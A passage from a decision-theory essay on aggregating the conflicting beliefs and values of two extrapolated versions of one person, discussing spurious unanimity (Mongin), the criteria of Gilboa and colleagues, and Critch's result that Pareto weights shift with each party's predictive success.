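One plan endows the family if the president wins and funds global health otherwise. The default is to found the school, which is now worth 0.5 to both versions whoever wins.

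| Beliefs | Values | Plan | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family version | Family version | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Health version | Health version | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Family version | Health version | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Health version | Family version | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both versions expect the plan to produce the outcome they want, so it passes the unanimity test if the set contains only the two original pairs. It fails once the agent recombines the beliefs and values in those pairs. When the versions share the same beliefs, adding mixtures of their utility functions can never make a plan that passed the test fail.

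With a probability *π* of a win and a weight *w* on *u*, the plan is worth

*πw + (1 − π)(1 − w)*.

This exceeds 0.5 only when *π* and *w* are both above 1/2 or both below it. The plan therefore looks good to anyone who expects the result that favours their preferred cause, and bad to anyone who expects the opposite.

Recombination also affects the other rules. If the plan and the school are the only options, the plan is the only maximal option and the only E-admissible one under the two original pairs. Recombination makes the school maximal and E-admissible as well. Maximin switches from the plan to the school, whose worst score is 0.5 against the plan's 0.2. Minimax regret no longer ranks one above the other, because each option's largest loss is 0.3.

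Recombination also creates a difficulty for Levi's defence of good compromises. Suppose the agent could endow the family or fund global health outright. The plan scores 0.8 under both original pairs, well above the midpoint between the best and worst options, so it should be permissible by Levi's argument about George and Tony. Yet under every recombined pair, the plan's value is a weighted average of the values of the two causes. It can therefore at most tie for best, and a fee of 0.01 would make it E-inadmissible. Levi can answer that a good compromise has to score well under all four pairs, and that the plan scores 0.2 under two of them. Whether the plan is a good compromise then depends on whether the recombined pairs should count.

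### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin calls this sort of agreement *spurious unanimity*, in which people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. His example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. One group considers the old way of life backward and wants the bridge because they expect it to end that way of life. The other group treasures the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin argues that an international organization should not use this agreement to justify funding the bridge.

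Mongin reasons that an observer needs grounds for a verdict, and that a bare preference doesn't provide them. They must come from the people's own reasons, which here conflict. The case also differs from one in which two independent arguments support the same conclusion. The traditionalists will regret the bridge if it transforms the country, and the modernizers will be disappointed if it changes little. Mongin adds that spurious unanimity doesn't commit the observer to opposing the bridge either.

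Agreement for conflicting reasons is common. Suppose two people assign different probabilities to at least one event, rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, and can divide events as finely as they like. Mongin shows that they then agree for conflicting reasons on infinitely many pairs of options.

Gilboa and colleagues use a somewhat different criterion. They count an agreement only if everyone affected prefers the change by their own beliefs and there is also some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. This allows a trade between Alice, who prefers apples, and Bob, who prefers bananas. It excludes a bet in which Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on the price of oil because she gives a high price a probability of 2/3 and he gives it 1/3. The mathematics is identical in the two examples, but Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil, whereas tastes cannot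 be mistaken.

This allows many deals between people who disagree. Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success, and the investor Barry thinks 30%. She is unwilling to risk her own money, but he is willing to risk his for half the profit. Both would want the deal whether the chance was 90% or 30%, so its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

The election plan fails this test against the school because the family version would prefer the plan only if a win were more likely than not, and the health version only if a loss were. If the default were worth only 0.4 to both, they would both prefer the plan at any probability of a win between 0.4 and 0.6. Gilboa and colleagues also mention a stricter test, suggested by Gayer, which requires each person to prefer the change under everybody's actual beliefs. For the savings, this means that all four pairs of beliefs and values must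 favor the change.

| What the agent requires | The plan passes if the default is worth less than |
|---|---|
| Each version prefers the plan by its own beliefs | 0.8 |
| Some single belief would also make both prefer it | 0.5 |
| Each version prefers it under both versions' beliefs | 0.2 |

None of these tests needs a common scale, but the second involves mixtures of values. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when every weighted average of the affected people's utilities is higher under the change in at least one state. With even weights on *u* and *v*, the plan is worth 0.5 whoever wins. That is no better than the school, so no shared belief can justify choosing the plan over the school. A shared belief can justify choosing it over a default worth 0.4, because under any weights the plan is worth more than 0.4 in at least one state.

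The argument for acting on the plan anyway is that each version, asked separately, would tell the agent to go ahead. Two people may be entitled to bet their own money against each other, but the woman's two versions have no separate property. The agent would be staking her savings on an election because she might have come to hold either of two incompatible forecasts. It seems better for the agent to settle the odds first, as far as its evidence allows, and then judge the plan by each version's values. With the odds fixed at 0.8, the plan is good for the family and bad for global health, so the two versions' values no longer both favor it.

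If the agent can't work out the odds, choosing a test is harder. Passing the second test shows only that some belief would justify the plan, and the evidence may not support that belief. The third test gives more assurance, but few plans will pass it if the versions' beliefs differ widely. An agent that follows Yudkowsky's advice to be slow to say yes could reject plans that fail the second test and act with confidence only on plans that pass the third.

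People can agree for the same reasons and still be wrong. Mongin considers limiting unanimity to cases where people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind their preference. This would avoid the impossibility theorem, but he finds it unconvincing because of an example in which one ball in a hundred in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, put it back, and privately tell an observer whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will answer "odd", since the other person has only a 1% chance of drawing one. If both answer "odd", the observer should conclude that both drew white balls and that the number is even.

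The two extrapolations could be in the same position if each has learned something the other hasn't. In the urn example, letting the two people hear each other's answers solves the problem, and both change their minds. The agent can do something similar by asking what each version would believe if it knew what the other believes and why.

### Weights that follow predictions

A designer who accepts such agreements at face value gets an agent whose priorities shift over time. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as two countries or a couple buying a household robot, who have different beliefs and values and build one machine to act for both. Each knows what the other believes, and they still disagree. They want a Pareto optimal policy, one that no other policy beats from both parties' points of view.

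Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes

*w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]*

for some nonnegative weights, where each party's expected utility uses that party's own beliefs. This is the kind of mixture in the table of election results, which no single pair produces. The paper then works out how the machine must behave as it learns. Once it has made some observations, it has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to them. A party whose predictions come true gains influence over what the machine pursues.

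In Critch's example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. If the robot starts with equal weights on their utilities, a red reading shifts the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then has a weighted total of 27, compared with 20 for splitting it. Critch shows that a robot with fixed weights cannot match this policy for both of them.

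With even starting weights, the rule produces the election plan for the savings. A win raises the weight on the family version to 0.8, so the family gets the money. If the agent kept acting for the woman and the family version was right about three such elections in a row, that version's weight would rise to 64/65, or about 98%. Global health would then count for almost nothing, because the version that cared about it was bad at predicting elections.

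Critch offers two interpretations. In the first, the machine settles bets between the parties. In the second, it acts as if a hidden fact determined both how the world works and whose values are correct, so evidence for one party's beliefs is also evidence for that party's values. Critch calls this hidden fact a fiction, but suggests that someone following such a policy might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

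Neither interpretation fits the savings agent well. Critch's parties have to agree on a machine before they will share one, and if they can't, they may build rival machines. The two versions of the woman have no such alternative, so the agent doesn't need to offer them attractive bets. And if the weights stand for how likely she was to become each version, the result of an election abroad isn't evidence about that. The agent might reasonably trust a version less if its predictions showed that its reflection had gone badly, but it would then be judging the quality of the extrapolation rather than settling a bet.

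The theorem also leaves the starting weights open. As Critch points out, a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto optimal too. The agent would still need a common scale to know which starting weights are equal. It can keep the weights from shifting relative to each other by using one probability function for both versions. Each observation then multiplies both weights by the same number, and Critch's rule reduces to maximizing a fixed mixture of *u* and *v*.
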